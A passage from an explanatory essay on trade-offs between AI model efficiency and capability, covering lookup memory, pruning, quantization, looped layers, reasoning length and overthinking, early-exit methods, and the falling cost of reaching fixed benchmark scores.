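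A different design can improve both. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) replaced some of a model's expert subnetworks with a table that the model searches using the last few words. An ordinary model uses several early layers to work out that "Alexander the Great" is one person, but the table can supply this directly. At the same total size and computation, their 27-billion-parameter model gained 3.4 points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 5 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. The team thinks the table leaves more layers free for reasoning.

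The model performed best when the table received 20% to 25% of the parameters that are inactive for any given token. Giving the table far more made the model worse, because looking things up can't replace computation. Knowledge and reasoning therefore still compete for parameters, but the new design makes better combinations of the two possible.

### What small models lose

Developers can make an efficient model by training a small one for a particular job. In 2023, Yao Fu and colleagues trained small versions of Google's FlanT5 to imitate a larger model's worked solutions to maths problems. The small models improved at maths but got worse at other kinds of reasoning. Fu's team argued that a small model has limited capacity, and that specialising concentrates this capacity on one ability. Limited capacity may be only part of the reason, since models trained by imitation also lose more of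 their earlier abilities than models trained with rewards.

Compression instead shrinks a model that has already been trained. One method, pruning, removes the weights that seem to matter least. In another 2023 study, Tian Jin and colleagues found that models became much worse at recalling facts after losing more than about 30% of their weights. They could still use information in the prompt after losing 60% to 70%, which suggests that a pruned model with a search tool might remain useful.

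Quantization stores each weight less precisely. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. In "Quantization Hurts Reasoning?" (2025), Ruikang Liu and colleagues found that reasoning models could keep nearly all their accuracy at 4 bits with a suitable method. Using fewer bits risked much larger losses, especially on difficult tasks.

A small model can also make up for some of its lost capacity by looping, or repeating some of its layers, which takes more computation but no extra parameters. Chen and colleagues trained a looped model and one more than twice its size with equal training compute:

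| Test | 2.9 billion parameters, one pass | 1.3 billion parameters, four passes |
|---|---|---|
| Varied reasoning tasks | 29.8 | 31.5 |
| School mathematics | 42.9 | 41.5 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 46.9 | 42.2 |
| Trivia | 39.8 | 27.1 |
| Average of 14 benchmarks | 50.2 | 46.7 |

The smaller model kept up with the larger one in reasoning but was far behind in trivia, as one would expect if looping adds computation but no room for facts. The larger model was also trained on about twice as much text, which may account for some of its advantage in knowledge. The smaller model needed less memory but used about 1.5 times as much computation per token when answering.

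### How much longer reasoning buys

Most of the improvement from reasoning training can come from using more computation on each answer. On a set of difficult maths problems, the philosopher Toby Ord found that training improved the score by 6 percentage points at the same length of answer. Training also taught the model to use chains of reasoning up to 30 times as long, which added 28 points but made each use about 30 times as expensive. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* also reports that extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output 10 to 20 times as long.

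METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, says many studies report that scores rise roughly with the logarithm of spending. If Ord's 28 points followed that pattern, each doubling of reasoning added about 5.7 points. The last doubling would have added as much reasoning as had been used up to that point.

More training can partly replace the compute a model uses to answer. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that models with more training compute score higher at any given answer length, so they can reach the same score with less reasoning. Comparisons between models therefore depend on how much compute each may use to answer. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* shows that raising this limit changes both how capable agents look and how fast they seem to be improving.

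Longer reasoning is less useful when the model lacks a fact that it can't work out by reasoning, such as someone's birthday. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that extra reasoning did not reliably help with questions that depend on knowledge.

More reasoning can even make models worse at easy questions. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues asked models questions such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, and added irrelevant statements about probability. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned more. In its written reasoning, it considered the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant numbers.

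In another task, models predicted students' grades from details of their lives. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on hours of study, which was the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Showing it other students' grades largely corrected this.

The researchers designed these tasks to provoke failures, and the models kept their accuracy on standard arithmetic tests as they reasoned longer. The results also varied by model. OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning when the distractions were code, though it started from a lower score.

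Gema and colleagues let models choose how long to reason and compared five answers to each question. When the questions contained five distractions, DeepSeek's R1 was right about 70% of the time in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest. The longer reasoning may have caused the errors, but a model may also write more because it is confused. The experiments that asked for longer reasoning are better evidence of whether length itself can do harm, and in those R1 showed no such drop on this task.

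One explanation for the harm is that errors accumulate. If each step in a 100-step chain has a 99% chance of being right, the chain has about a 37% chance of containing no mistakes, although a model can sometimes notice and correct a mistake. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) instead attributes the errors to limits on what attention can keep track of. It also cites a finding that the best length of reasoning gets shorter as models become more capable, so better models may waste more reasoning if developers allow them the same amount.

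### Matching effort to the question

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, measured the waste more directly. They took finished chains of reasoning from six models, cut each one at many points, and had the model answer 16 times from each cut. This compares different amounts of the same reasoning, so the tendency of confused answers to be longer can't distort the result. On average, 64% of the reasoning came after accuracy first peaked, and accuracy at the end was 9 percentage points below that peak.

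The 9 points are probably an overestimate, because the highest of many noisy measurements is partly luck. An average chain had about 32 cuts. If the true chance of a right answer were 50% at every cut, the highest measured accuracy would still be about 75%, and accuracy would seem to fall 25 points by the end of the chain. Luck matters less when a model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

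A lot of wasted reasoning also did not always mean a large loss of accuracy. On one set of maths problems, 79% of the reasoning came after the peak, but accuracy fell by less than 2 points. On graduate-level science questions, it fell by 17 points. A developer could therefore save much of the computation on the maths problems without losing much accuracy.

The paper compares three ways to do this:

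- **Routing** decides before answering whether a question needs any reasoning.
- **A fixed budget** sets a limit for each question in advance.
- **Early exit** watches the reasoning and decides when to stop.

With perfect hindsight, early exit gave the best accuracy for a given amount of reasoning, followed by fixed budgets and then routing. This order was guaranteed because early exit can stop wherever a budget would, and a budget can be zero or unlimited, which are routing's only two options.

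Real systems cannot use hindsight, and the published methods the team tested fell short of these ideals. Good calibration would save computation here too, by helping a system stop at the right time.

### The falling price of a fixed score

The strongest evidence against a lasting conflict between efficiency and capability is how quickly the cost of reaching a given score falls. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware multiplies computation per dollar by about 1.5 each year, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same work to about a third. Together these would lower the cost by a factor of 4.5 a year, which they round down to four. At that rate, work that takes a billion dollars of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

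Prices have fallen faster than that since 2023. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and a 2026 estimate that it falls 13-fold on average for reasoning, mathematics and science. At the 13-fold rate, a $100 job would cost about 60 cents after two years. Some of the drop comes from companies competing on price, so it overstates how much the required computation has fallen.

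A trade-off can exist at every date while prices fall like this. Suppose that spending ten times as much always adds 10 points to a score, and that the price of any given score falls tenfold each year:

| Spending per question | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| 10 cents | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| $1 | 70 | 80 | 90 |

In any one year, a higher score costs more. But a score of 70 that costs a dollar at first costs a cent two years later. If AGI means matching people, the target stays roughly fixed, so a system that is too expensive when it first reaches that target could soon become affordable.

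However, a model that matches an older model's score may not match its other abilities. A small model that reasons well may equal a large one's mathematics score and still know much less, as Chen and colleagues' looped model did. The 13-fold figure covers subjects in which reasoning helps a lot, so the price of broad knowledge or good vision may be falling more slowly. Lower prices also don't show that models learn from less data, which Chollet's definition requires.

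Falling prices also help only users who need a fixed level of performance, such as a company that can wait for invoice sorting to get cheaper. Genewein and colleagues point out that cyber-defence may always need the most capable models, because attackers can afford better ones every year too. A company defending its network would then have to keep paying for the best model available.
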